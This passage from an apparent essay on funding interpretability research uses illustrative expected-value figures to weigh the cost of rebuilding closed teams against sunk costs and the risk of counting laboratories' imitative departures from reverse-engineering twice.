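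Reviving a closed team also takes stronger evidence. At q = 0.40, a finding justifies a pilot by an existing team if it is 1.33 times as likely when the approach scales as when it doesn't. If the team has closed, the ratio must be about 3.3. The finding with a ratio of four would still justify rebuilding the team, but the plan would be worth only 2 instead of 10.

The cost of rebuilding can therefore be a reason to keep a team together without starting its main programme. Suppose q is 0.40 now and the funder expects news within a year that is equally likely to move it to 0.60 or 0.20. If q rises to 0.60, the pilot will be worth 8 units to a funder who still has the team and nothing to one who must rebuild it. Keeping the team is worth half of that, or 4 units, if the year's delay does no other harm. The team could do related applied work in the meantime, provided this produces at most 4 units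 less than the best alternative use of the same people.

The rebuilding cost of 8 is invented, and the real figure depends on where the researchers go. DeepMind and Anthropic reassigned researchers within the same company, and much of what they know about model internals is useful in both agendas. If rebuilding cost only 2, the threshold for restarting would be 0.48, and a funder could respond to news almost freely. The cost would be much higher for an independent group whose members had scattered. Anthropic's remaining basic science may keep its restarting cost low, regardless of what the research finds.

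### Sunk costs and the difficulty of stopping

Funders can easily confuse rebuilding costs with sunk costs, which they have already paid and can't recover. If a team has spent three years on reverse-engineering, those years matter only through what they produced, such as trained staff, working tools and a partial explanation that someone could finish, even though the team may feel that stopping would waste them. To separate the two kinds of cost, a funder can ask whether a newcomer who inherited the team and its results for free would pay for the next stage. If not, the present funder shouldn't either.

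Stopping a doubtful programme can be harder than starting one. Supporters sometimes argue the opposite as a reason to continue, and the rebuilding cost in the example makes them right in one sense. But the staff have reasons to defend their programme, and outsiders who can't judge the research have little basis for challenging them, so a funder who continues "for now" may continue for years. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* observes that many researchers stay too long with unproductive work and few leave too early.

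The DeepMind case shows that a team can stop. It had put much of a year into SAEs, but within a few months of the first disappointing tests it published the results and moved on. This was probably easier because the same people were kept on to work on other problems, so stopping didn't threaten their jobs. The case is also unusual. One commenter thanked Nanda for writing the post because "most people pivot quietly", and teams that never pivot write nothing, so published accounts make changing course look easier than it usually is.

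### Imitation between laboratories

The laboratories that recently left full reverse-engineering had good reasons, but a funder can't treat each departure as independent evidence that the agenda doesn't work, because the teams had been learning from each other throughout. DeepMind's post thanks Lindsey for commenting on drafts and for having made some of its points earlier. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) used the steering work by Lindsey's team as evidence for the new approach. A year later, Lindsey announced Anthropic's shift.

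The same thing may have happened with SAEs. agarriga writes in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* that the field's enthusiasm seemed to turn when DeepMind announced that it was disappointed. Some researchers had presumably seen the negative results themselves, while others may have relied on DeepMind's judgement. The earlier enthusiasm could have spread the same way. A long-standing sceptic who commented on DeepMind's post partly blames a culture of "genius worship" for the field's years of interest in mechanistic interpretability.

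Counting the same evidence twice can reverse a decision. At q = 0.60, the staged plan is worth 8. Suppose a laboratory's departure is twice as likely if reverse-engineering doesn't scale than if it does. One departure lowers the pass probability from 0.20 to 0.11 and the plan's value to zero, so the funder is indifferent. A second, independent departure would lower the probability to 0.06 and the value to −4.7. If the second laboratory was only following the first, its departure adds no evidence, and the funder should still value the plan at zero.

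Departures also leave more for others to do. If 30 of 150 reverse-engineers switch to applied work, then in the logarithmic model the next person to join the remaining 120 adds 25% more than before. If the 30 left because of evidence that cuts the pass probability from 0.20 to 0.11, the return still falls by about 31% overall. If they were following a fashion, the funder should move money towards reverse-engineering even though the laboratories are leaving it. To find out which, the funder can ask the people who left what result changed their minds and whether they had seen it before the other laboratory's announcement.
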